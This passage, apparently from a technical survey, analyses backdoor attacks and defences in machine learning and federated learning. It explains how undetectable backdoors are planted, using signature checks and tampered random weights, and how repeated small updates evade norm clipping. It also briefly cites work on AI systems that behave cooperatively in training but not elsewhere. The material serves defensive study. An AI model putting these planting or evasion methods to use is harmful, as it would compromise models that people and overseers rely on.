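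The authors replied that Proposition 2 shows only that some backdoors are hard to detect, and that Proposition 1 confirms the hardness for non-uniform data. Proposition 1 does hold for any data distribution, because its statement doesn't involve one. For the same reason, it can't show that a backdoor lies in a rare part of the real data, or that a gradient search would miss it.

The random pattern is a better answer to the reviewer. Any fixed image, whether a photograph or static, has a probability of at most $e^{-n/8}$ of matching a random pattern closely enough to fall in the region. Averaged over all patterns, the region therefore has at most that probability under any distribution of images, so almost every choice of pattern makes it extremely rare. The argument no longer needs to assume uniform data. However, the backdoor now responds to images that resemble a random black-and-white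 pattern, which makes it closer to an artificial trigger that fills the whole picture than to a natural input such as a Southwest plane.

Another reviewer asked for a rule of thumb to help practitioners build defences. The authors suggested main-task accuracy, arguing that if it hasn't suffered on a representative test set, the backdoor must be sufficiently small. This is reasonable for large backdoors, but accuracy is too imprecise to reveal small ones. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a backdoor that affected 0.1% of the data would change about ten answers, while an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 40 answers. Normal accuracy therefore rules out a backdoor on a common kind of input, but not one on a rare kind.

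## Stronger hardness results and their limits

Proposition 1 shows that some networks are hard to check, but it gives an attacker no way to produce one. Later cryptographic work shows that an attacker who controls the training can plant backdoors that no feasible test would find, provided that some widely trusted assumptions hold. These results are much stronger than Wang and colleagues' two propositions, but they concern backdoors that work differently from one trained on mislabelled Southwest planes, and none of them involves federated averaging.

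### Three kinds of hardness

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a fast method may still solve most instances. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, meaning that randomly generated instances are almost always hard, because a cipher that is secure for only a few unusual keys is useless. Whoever generates an instance can also keep a secret that makes it easy to solve.

A problem is statistically hard when the data contain too little information to solve it, however much computing time is available. For example, no one can reliably tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time after seeing only ten tosses.

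The difficulty also depends on the defender's goal. Detection may mean deciding whether a model has a backdoor, whether a given input triggers one, or which training examples planted it. Removal means obtaining a model, or just an answer, that the attacker did not choose, and a defender may achieve this without learning whether there was a backdoor.

### A backdoor with a secret key

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a dishonest outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company's training program produces a model and a secret key, and a second program uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model's answer changes. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

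Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many others. The company builds the check into the model. It reads each input as a message $w$, a desired answer $y$ (0 or 1) and a possible signature $\sigma$, and the model $\tilde h$ computes

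$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the honest model. An attacker with the private key signs the message and writes the signature into the input, for instance into digits that nobody looks at closely.

A simpler version shows why such inputs don't occur by chance. It divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and gives each group a secret random bit, which determines whether the group's count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. An input passes only if every group matches its bit. With 100 groups, any given input passes with probability $2^{-100}$, but someone who knows the bits can make any input pass by changing at most 100 signs. Signatures are more secure because, in the simpler version, an observer could read the secret bits from the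 network or work them out from enough altered inputs.

The theorem assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It applies to every training procedure and protects the attacker from a defender who can query the model but not read its weights. A defender who reads the weights might notice the signature check but could not find an input that triggers it.

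An edge-case backdoor lacks this protection because the inputs that trigger it already exist. Undetectability requires every efficient test to fail, but a test that happens to use a photograph of a Southwest plane would reveal the backdoor, so it is detectable in this sense. A defender without a specific suspicion still has to guess which kind of photograph to try, but that is much easier than guessing a key. If the attacker chose among a million recognisable kinds of photograph, a defender with examples of them all would find the error by testing each kind, whereas a random 128-bit key has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values.

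With a signing key, as with a pixel trigger, the attacker can control the model's answer on any input, but only after altering that input. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that random spot-checks miss errors on rare inputs, which would include edge-case backdoors, but their theorems concern backdoors with keys.

A federated client would also struggle to install a signature check. The server fixes the network's architecture, so the client would have to write the check into the existing weights and keep it intact through averaging. Model replacement could do this, but later training might still damage the check. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make any network immune to further training by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. However, the three copies need a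 larger network than the server sent out. Honest clients would also be unable to improve the model, and an operator would soon notice that training had stopped.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction withstands a defender who can read every weight and also has the training data. It covers a restricted kind of training, in which the network has one hidden layer of random weights that never change and only the final layer learns. Each hidden unit computes

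$$\phi(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b)\big)$$

where $g$ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, $\langle g, x \rangle$ is the sum of the products of its entries with those of the input, and $b$ is a random shift.

The attacker draws $g$ from a slightly different distribution, so that its product with a secret key $\omega$, $\langle g, \omega \rangle$, is almost always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $\omega$ to an input therefore shifts each unit's cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, if $\langle g, x \rangle + b$ is 0.1, the unit outputs about 0.81. If $\langle g, \omega \rangle$ is 3.5, adding $\omega$ raises the sum to 3.6 and the output becomes about −0.81. Because every unit's output changes sign, the weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

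Recognising the altered weights is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A fast test that worked on typical backdoored networks would yield a fast quantum algorithm for even the hardest instances of those problems. The proof derives average-case hardness from a worst-case assumption, which Proposition 1 does not do.

The result also connects backdoors to adversarial examples more firmly than Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 does. Even if some training method produced models with no adversarial examples, an attacker could make a model that no efficient test could distinguish from them but that had an adversarial example near every input. Nobody could then certify an untrusted model as robust just by inspecting it.

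The dishonest company follows the prescribed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. A federated client cannot do this if the server draws the initial weights. Clients also normally train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor could survive such training. They doubt that data poisoning, the simplest method for an edge-case attacker, can be undetectable in their sense, because some defences find statistical traces of the poisoned examples.

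Later work has extended these results but still relies on altered inputs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same definition, in which the attacker activates the backdoor with a key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a result that does not depend on the defender having limited computing power, for networks whose first layer compresses the input with random Gaussian weights. For any input, the attacker has a different one that the network treats as the same. Up to a certain strength, such a backdoor leaves no useful statistical trace in the model. Stronger backdoors do leave a statistical difference, so the attacker would have to rely on the defender's limited computing power, but they were difficult to break in preliminary experiments. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could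 gain other forms of control.

### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of judging the whole model, the defender has to flag the input that sets off the backdoor when it arrives. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal{F}$.
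2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal{D}$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the function and use it to label more random inputs, but has no other source of labels.

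If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of labels. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. Defence is therefore reliable only if $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})$.

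The defender can win by relearning the function from a small sample. It labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the function it received, uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the function's own answer. A sample of that size has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any input whose label the attacker changed, so the backdoor usually doesn't affect the prediction. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 100 and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time.

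Neural networks are far more flexible. Their VC dimension can exceed their number of parameters, which was about 9.2 million for the CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 experiments. If the attacker changed the label of one input in 100,000, the product of VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ would be about 92, and the theorem would guarantee nothing better than a coin toss. The theorem lets the attacker choose the worst possible distribution, so defence may be easier on real photographs.

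### When the attacker picks the input

In this game $x^*$ is chosen at random, whereas an edge-case attacker chooses its own inputs. The voting strategy relies on predictions being right on average over random inputs. In the example above, each prediction is wrong on at most 0.05% of those inputs, but that 0.05% could include every photograph of a person in Cretan costume. If an attacker chose those photographs, the defence would fail on all of them.

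Christiano and colleagues introduced the rule because defence can otherwise be impossible. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew $x^*$ before choosing $f$, it could make $x^*$ the special input of $f$ and a different random input the special input of $f^*$. The defender would see one random special input and, almost always, an unrelated input to judge, whether it received $f$ or $f^*$. Even unlimited computing power would not help, although the VC dimension of this class is only 1.

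Edge cases present a similar problem. If a model labels a Southwest plane as a truck, a defender who knows only how the model labels other photographs can't tell whether an attacker or honest training caused the error. A person can see that the label is wrong, but the defender in the game doesn't know this.

Christiano and colleagues are most interested in applying their work to AI systems that might behave cooperatively in training and uncooperatively elsewhere. They acknowledge a related limit in this application, which is that the situations in which such a system misbehaved would not be chosen at random.

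### What obfuscation can hide

The prediction method behind the general theorem takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it instead. An even faster defence exists for decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random and the tree is not too large, the defender only has to count the questions. A backdoor that affects few inputs involves an unusually long series, since each extra question halves the number of random inputs that get that far.

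For richer classes, Christiano and colleagues prove that fast defence is impossible under cryptographic assumptions. Their example is polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of logic gates whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The attacker then makes a "punctured" key that gives the right answer everywhere except at $x^*$, writes in the wrong answer there, and obfuscates the circuit. The new circuit differs from the original on one of the $2^n$ possible $n$-bit inputs. The defender can't work out the correct answer at $x^*$, because that answer looks random without the full key.

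The proof assumes one-way functions and an efficient obfuscator, a program that rewrites circuits so that no fast test can determine which of two equivalent circuits was the original. Letting the attacker choose $x^*$ undermines the voting defence but not the negative result, because the attacker could still choose $x^*$ at random.

This result still has little bearing on edge cases in practice, because the correct labels in the proof look random, while anyone can see that a Southwest plane is a plane. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although trained networks may be hard to interpret in a looser sense. They note that a defender with the original key could easily find the trigger, so knowing how a model was produced may help. A federated server has some of this information because it can keep earlier global models and compare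 their answers, but honest training also changes answers.

### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) study a defender who has the whole training set and wants to find the poisoned examples. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then tended to make the trained model predict "cat". Adding a tennis ball to an image can likewise make a model trained on the unmodified data predict "tennis ball". They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature.

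The claim is based on examples instead of a proof, but it fits edge cases better than the cryptographic theorems do, because edge-case inputs are natural. The main difference is that the examples have correct labels, such as "cat" for a cat with a hat, while the attacker labels planes "truck". A person who looked at the attacker's training data would see the wrong labels, but in federated learning only the attacker sees those data.

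Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption that makes detection possible. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how well the model does on examples with feature $\phi$ after training on $k$ such examples. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in equally many examples. If this holds and a linear formula predicts accurately enough how the training examples affect the model, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem.

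That problem is NP-hard in general, but an approximate search worked well. In one CIFAR-10 test with an artificial trigger, removing the most suspicious tenth of the training examples raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 86.6% to 85.1%.

The assumption is less convincing for edge cases. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, because a single extra picture can quickly improve accuracy on it. Honest examples of rare breeds could therefore look as suspicious as mislabelled Southwest planes. The method also requires retraining on many random subsets of the data, and a federated server does not hold that data. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each experiment.

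### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether one detector could work against every attack. In their game, clean training examples come from a distribution $P_0$. With probability one half, an attacker replaces a share of them with examples from another distribution, $P_b$. The detector normally has only the trained model and some clean data, but the impossibility theorem holds even if it is given the full training set and the exact $P_0$. The detector has to work for every pair $P_0$ and $P_b$ that are at least $1 - \beta$ apart, on a scale where 1 means that the distributions don't overlap.

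If the number of possible inputs is infinite and some overlap is allowed, no detector can guarantee a lower error rate than a coin toss. If there are $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible inputs and this number is large, an error rate of at most $\alpha$ requires a training set of roughly

$$N \ge \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound is about $10^{3697}$ examples for images like those in CIFAR-10 and a few dozen for Iris, a small table of flower measurements.

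A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 at random and replaces all the training data with draws from those. A set of 40 examples will then contain a repeat more than half the time, whereas 40 clean examples almost never will. Until the first repeat, the defender cannot tell the attacker's data from clean data. With about $10^{7398}$ possible images, the defender would never see a repeat.

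The hardness is statistical, so faster computers would not help. The theorem applies to detectors that have to work against every attack, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific cases. A mislabelled edge case may be one of them, because a training example in this game includes its label. If clean data never contain a plane labelled "truck", a detector that knows $P_0$ can detect the attack from one such example. A federated server can't do this because it has neither the clients' examples nor an exact description of $P_0$. The theorem is therefore not the reason edge cases are hard to detect in federated learning. It also assumes that all examples come independently from one distribution, which fits poorly with clients whose data differ.

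### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even on undetectable backdoors, and compares it to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting modulo 10 gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions, possibly including 7 + 5. The user can pick a random number, such as 6, and ask for 7 + 6 (which is 3), 5 − 6 (which is 9) and finally 3 + 9 (which is 2, the correct answer). Each attempt relies on three answers, so it fails less than half the time. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

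The same principle applies to models that predict a number, assuming that the true values lie close to a linear function. To estimate the value at a suspicious input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, gets the model's predictions for them, and extrapolates linearly to $x^*$. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all inputs, so the attacker's rare errors seldom affect either one. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates.

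This method requires no clean data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions $n$. However, it can amplify small errors in the model by a factor proportional to $n$, and the attacker can still shift the answer within that larger margin of error. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for some functions of random bits, such as shallow decision trees.

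In this game, the attacker chooses the input and nature chooses the data, which matches an edge-case attack well. The defender makes no assumption about the attack and can check the model's average accuracy on a small random sample. But it must know how the inputs are distributed and that the true labels follow a simple rule. No such rule is known for photographs or tweets. Without one, the defender could train a new model on clean data, but a federation has no central store of clean data.

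A simpler approach is to average the model's outputs over slightly altered copies of an input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this can neutralise backdoors that depend on small changes, if the defender knows a limit on the size of those changes and the true values vary smoothly. Averaging does little against edge cases, because a slightly noisy photograph of a Southwest plane still shows one, and the model may well label every copy a truck. The 2024 method avoids this problem by querying points that tend to be far from the suspicious input.

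Removal in this sense also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Goldwasser and colleagues require the final label to be essentially the one a clean model would give, and a clean model with good average accuracy can still be wrong on rare inputs. It would probably recognise a Southwest plane, but it might only guess the label for a person in Cretan costume.

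## What a limit on update size can and cannot prevent

A server that can't find a backdoor in the finished model can still limit how much each client changes the model during training. Under norm clipping with a bound $M$, the server replaces each update $\Delta$ with

$$\text{clip}(\Delta) = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a bound of 2, an update of length 8 keeps its direction, but every entry shrinks to a quarter. An update of length 1.5 passes unchanged.

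Clipping stops plain model replacement. Suppose a round has ten equally weighted clients, and one is an attacker whose backdoored model is at a distance of 4 from the global model. To replace the global model, the attacker has to send an update of length 40. If the server clips this update to 2, it moves the global model by only 0.2, a twentieth of the way to the backdoored model.

In "weak" differential privacy, the server limits the size of each update and then adds a small random number to every parameter. Formal differential privacy uses the same two steps, but with enough noise to prove a limit on how much any one client can affect the result. Sun and colleagues chose an amount of noise that worked against backdoors in their tests, and did not aim to protect privacy.

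### The result of 2019

In the digit experiments by Sun and colleagues, the server picked 30 of the 3,383 clients per round, and the attacker targeted about 300 sevens written by 30 chosen people. In the main tests of the defences, one attacker took part in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of the clients, or about 113. Even without a defence, the attack was much weaker when attackers made up less than 1% of the clients.

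Sun and colleagues found that in most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2. They tested bounds of 3, 5 and 10 against an attacker who knew the bound and scaled its update to stay within it. A bound of 3 stopped this attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. A bound of 5 wasn't enough by itself, but adding noise weakened the attack further with little loss of accuracy.

The paper gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise in the text, but as the standard deviation in the plot. A variance of 0.025 means a standard deviation of about 0.158, more than six times as much noise.

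The attack also became harder as the number of chosen writers grew from 10 to 50. Sun and colleagues expected this because the model had more handwriting styles to mislabel and honest clients had correct examples that could repair the damage. Both reasons favour an attacker with a narrow target that honest clients seldom see, such as an edge case.

### Short updates can carry a backdoor

The length of an update doesn't show which inputs it affects. One update of length 1 might slightly improve the model's predictions for everybody, while another of the same length might change its answers only on sentences about Athens. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, even a small change in the weights can be enough to create a backdoor.

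In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the lengths of some backdoored updates. To make a next-word model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the attacker needed an update of length 53.3 after scaling. Replacing "is" with "tastes", which was almost 800 times rarer in their Reddit data, reduced the required length to 26.7. Replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it from 53.3 to 89.5. These are only a few variants of one sentence, but they suggest that an edge-case attacker, who can choose both the context and the answer, needs the shortest updates when the context is unusual and the answer is common.

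### How far small steps can go

An attacker can also stay within the bound and come back. If it takes part $N$ times and has a share $w$ of the weight in each round, its updates can move the global model by at most

$$\text{total shift} \le N \cdot w \cdot M$$

Suppose the server limits each update to a length of 2 and averages updates from ten equally weighted clients per round, and an attacker submits one of those updates every ten rounds for 500 rounds. Each of the attacker's 50 updates can move the model by up to 0.2, for a total of up to 10, which is five times the longest update the server would accept. The attacker reaches this total only if all its updates point in the same direction and honest training does not reverse any of them.

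The second condition matters a great deal. With a bound of 3 and 30 clients, the attacker in the 2019 tests could move the model by up to 0.1 per round, or 10 over 100 rounds. That is the same total distance in a fifth of the time, yet the attack still failed against a target that honest clients could correct.

Suppose the backdoor needs a shift of 1, and honest training undoes 1% of the accumulated shift in every round. With a bound of 2, the attacker adds an average of 0.02 per round, so the shift settles at about 2, where gains and losses cancel, and the backdoor works. If the server tightens the bound to 0.2, the shift settles at about 0.2 and the backdoor never works. If honest training undoes none of the shift, the tighter bound only delays the backdoor from about round 50 to about round 500.

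Tightening the bound also shortens honest updates, which slows training. Once the bound is shorter than every client's update, clipping makes them all the same length. Tightening it further shrinks the attacker's and the honest clients' updates equally, so the attacker's share of each round's change stays about the same.

### Edge cases under clipping and noise

Wang and colleagues tested their attacks against clipping and weak noise, attacking once every ten rounds. Both forms of model poisoning got past these defences when the attacker scaled its updates to fit the bound. Data poisoning also got past clipping, although a client that trains in the prescribed way has no direct control over the length of its update. The small contributions probably added up, as under plain averaging.

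When a NeurIPS reviewer asked about the strength of these defences, the authors replied that stricter bounds had lowered backdoor and main-task accuracy, and had sometimes kept the model from fully converging. They had therefore tuned the defences so that main-task accuracy on the digits reached about 90% within 500 rounds. Strong noise did stop the attack, but they considered the loss of main-task accuracy too high, and the loss was greatest on rare inputs.

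The experiments show that edge-case backdoors survive the limits on update size that an operator would probably choose, but not that every limit fails. An operator willing to train for longer could use a tighter limit, but longer training also gives the attacker more rounds.

### Common and rare targets under the same bound

The 2019 and 2020 experiments differed in too many ways for a clean comparison. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) compared common and rare targets in one set-up. The common targets were ordinary sevens and green cars, and the rare ones were European-style sevens and Southwest planes, all with the same false labels as in the earlier studies. The experiments used 3,383 clients for the digits, with 30 per round, and 100 clients for CIFAR-10, with 40 per round.

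They set the bound at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. A fixed bound becomes too loose during training because honest clients' updates shrink as the model converges. The median shrinks with them, and attackers can't move it far unless they make up about half of the clients. The resulting bounds ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for CIFAR-10, and they didn't slow training.

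| Attack | Common targets | Rare targets |
|---|---|---|
| One client in one round, no bound | Backdoor almost gone after a few rounds | Backdoor lasts at least 200 rounds on digits |
| One client in one round, with the bound | Fails | Fails |
| One client in every round, with the bound | Backdoor accuracy stays below 10% | Reaches 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10 |

If the clients in a round had equal weight, the attacker needed a total shift of at most about 2 to reach 50% on the digits and at most about 35 on CIFAR-10. The bound slowed the attacker, but the backdoor kept growing because little in the honest clients' data contradicted the false labels.

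Two further tests support this explanation. Despite the bound, the model learned false labels for images of pure random noise almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds. Lycklama and colleagues also turned the common targets into rare inputs by adding an artificial pixel pattern, and backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85 points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10.

Green cars are a doubtful example of a common target, since CIFAR-10 contains only 30 pictures of them. They also resemble the other cars in honest clients' data, which may explain part of the result on CIFAR-10.

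A limit on update size also offers less protection as the attacker gains more clients, even for common targets. On the digits, the attack on ordinary sevens almost never succeeded with up to two attackers among the 30 clients in a round, but succeeded more than 50% of the time with eight. Data poisoning did at least 60% as well as model poisoning in these tests. Clipping had removed much of the advantage of model poisoning, which lets an attacker send any update, so the attacker mainly had to outweigh the honest data.

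Lycklama and colleagues still recommend norm bounds. Without a bound, a single compromised client can plant a backdoor the first time the server selects it. A bound forces the attacker to take part repeatedly, which means controlling more than 1% of the clients when the server selects randomly from a large pool. They point out that this could be hundreds of thousands of devices. The argument is convincing for phones but much weaker for ten hospitals that all train in every round, because one dishonest hospital can then take part every time.

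### Enforcing a bound on hidden updates

Norm clipping conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, because the server has to measure an update's length before shortening it. The server could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a dishonest client would not comply. Sun and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that cryptographic proofs might solve this problem, and described doing so efficiently as an open area of research.

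RoFL, the system the later paper is named after, takes this approach. Each client sends its masked update with a commitment, which hides the update's values from the server and prevents the client from changing them afterwards. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update is within the bound and reveals nothing else about it. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and marks the client as corrupt.

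The server can add the commitments together without opening them, so it can also check the total. Without this check, a dishonest client could send a small update and then corrupt the sum by using inconsistent masks.

Clients in RoFL report the lengths of their updates openly so that the median can be computed, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy. The proof covers only length, so a client that trains on mislabelled Southwest planes will pass if its update stays within the bound.

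### What differential privacy guarantees against several attackers

Formal differential privacy limits the effect of a client on the whole of training, however often it takes part. Let $T(D)$ be the model that results from training with a set of clients $D$, and let $D'$ be the same set with one client added or removed. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at the level of clients if, for every set of models $A$,

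$$\Pr[T(D') \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[T(D) \in A] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

The definition isn't about backdoors, but $A$ can be any set of models, including all those that label a certain Southwest plane "truck". Let $p_0$ be the chance that honest training alone produces such a model. Adding $k$ attackers one at a time applies the inequality $k$ times, which gives

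$$\Pr[\text{backdoor}] \le e^{k\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

Suppose $p_0$ is 1%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore. One attacker can raise the chance of the error to at most 1.6%, and five can raise it to at most 12%. With ten attackers, the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the chance of the error.

This is a guarantee against a few attackers, on rare inputs as well as common ones, but it ensures only that the model will behave much as it would have without them. If honest training would probably have mislabelled a photograph of someone in Cretan costume anyway, $p_0$ is already high and the limit is of little use.

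The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of attackers grows. If attackers compromised 0.5% of the phones used to train Google's Japanese keyboard model, or 42,500 phones, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.00006 to hold them to the 12% in the example.

### Why a little noise guarantees almost nothing

The noise of 2019 illustrates how weak a guarantee can be. With a bound of 5 and 30 equal clients, one attacker can move the average update by up to 5/30, or 0.167. Assume that the server adds the noise to this average, and let $\mu$ be the attacker's shift divided by the standard deviation of the noise. After $r$ rounds with an attacker in each, the best available limit on the chance of the backdoor is

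$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) + \mu\sqrt{r}\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The square root appears because the attacker's shifts add up in one direction, while the random noise partly cancels itself out.

The noise soon stops giving a useful guarantee, whether 0.025 is its standard deviation or its variance. If it is the standard deviation, $\mu$ is 6.7, and the limit rises from 1% to over 99.99% after one round. If it is the variance, $\mu$ is about 1.05, and the limit rises to 10% after one round and 99.8% after 25.

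The attack may still fail, since weak noise did reduce backdoor accuracy in the 2019 tests. But those tests covered only some attacks and targets. Without a meaningful guarantee, we can't conclude from them that the same noise will work against an error that honest clients don't correct.

### Privacy noise in experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise in 2018 on next-word prediction, with 1,000 clients per round. The backdoored updates for five of the attacker's ten sentences exceeded a clipping bound of 15, but other sentences worked well as backdoors when the attacker controlled 5% of the clients in the round. Bounds and noise levels that made the attack ineffective also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

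Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested four backdoors, each with one attacker in every round. In central differential privacy, the server clips the updates and adds noise. The noise here was stronger than in the weak version.

| Backdoor | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | With clipping | With clipping and weak noise | With central privacy | Main-task accuracy, no defence / central privacy |
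|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with one altered pixel | 88% | 7% or 37% | 16% | 6% | 92% / 78% |
| Red cars labelled "cat" | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% | 84% / 78% |
| Three sentences about London | 78–83% | 60–70% | 55–60% | 39–50% | about 19% / 16% |
| Tweets containing "I feel great" | 95% | 43% | 35% | 15% | 80% / 55% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping or weak noise. For the digits, this depends on the clipping bound. Their summary uses a bound of 5, which left backdoor accuracy at 37%. A bound of 3 lowered it to 7%, almost as low as central differential privacy did, and kept main-task accuracy at around 90%. For the tweets, central differential privacy left the model only slightly more accurate than random guessing, if positive and negative tweets are equally common.

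The London sentences are the closest to an edge case, because they resemble the Athens sentences of 2020. They were also the hardest to defend against. Even with central privacy, the model completed them as the attacker wanted about 40 to 50% of the time.

The formal guarantee can't explain these reductions. It assumes the server selects clients at random. About ten of the 51,548 Reddit clients took part in each round, so an attacker present in every round corresponds to around 5,000 compromised clients. With that many compromised clients and the test's $\varepsilon$ of 1.2, the formula for several attackers gives no useful limit. Central privacy helped in practice because clipping and noise disrupted this particular attack.

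Naseri and colleagues also tested local differential privacy, in which clients add noise themselves while training. This also lowered backdoor accuracy when every client complied, including the attackers. When the attackers left out the noise, the attack was stronger than with no defence, because local differential privacy restricts what honest clients can contribute and so gives more influence to a client that ignores the rules. Leaving out the noise requires control over the client's training, which an attacker limited to data poisoning does not have.

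### Certified defences

A certified defence proves, for each prediction, how large an attack would have to be to change it. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes such a defence against federated backdoors. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual, clips the length of the whole global model, and adds noise to its parameters. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among them on each input.

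The proof compares the actual training run with an imagined run in which the attackers had left their data unaltered. If the two final models are close together, the noise blurs the difference between them and the votes have the same winner. For one attacker, the certificate covers any alteration of its training examples shorter than

$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma \sqrt{-\ln\big(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}}{\sqrt{2}\; L\, s\, \sqrt{\kappa}}$$

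Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the attack round, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are bounds on the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up. The constant $L$ limits how strongly a change in an example can affect training. The attacker's strength $s$ is the product of its weight, scaling factor, number of training steps, step size and share of poisoned examples. The factor $\kappa$ is at most 1 and shrinks as later rounds of clipping and noise weaken the attack. Doubling the noise doubles the radius if the votes stay the same, and doubling the attacker's weight halves it.

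The theorem requires a convex loss function, which excludes ordinary neural networks, and Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on logistic regression. It also requires all the attackers to strike in the same round and train honestly afterwards, whereas the edge-case attacker in the 2020 experiments returned every tenth round. Xie and colleagues suggest that their analysis could extend to repeated attacks.

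They also think the certificate could cover edge-case backdoors if each rare image is treated as a complete alteration of an ordinary one. They didn't test this, and such alterations would be hard to cover. The radius measures how far the attacker has changed its examples, and replacing a photograph of a truck with one of a Southwest plane changes far more than adding a small patch. The server also has no information about the size of the actual alteration, so it can't check whether a given certificate applies.

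A larger radius requires more noise, which lowered accuracy even in these simple models. The loss was greater in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), which tested *CRFL* against a newer attack called F3BA. The noise that stopped F3BA in most rounds cut main-task accuracy nearly in half compared with plain averaging.

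## Outlier rejection and its cost to unusual honest clients

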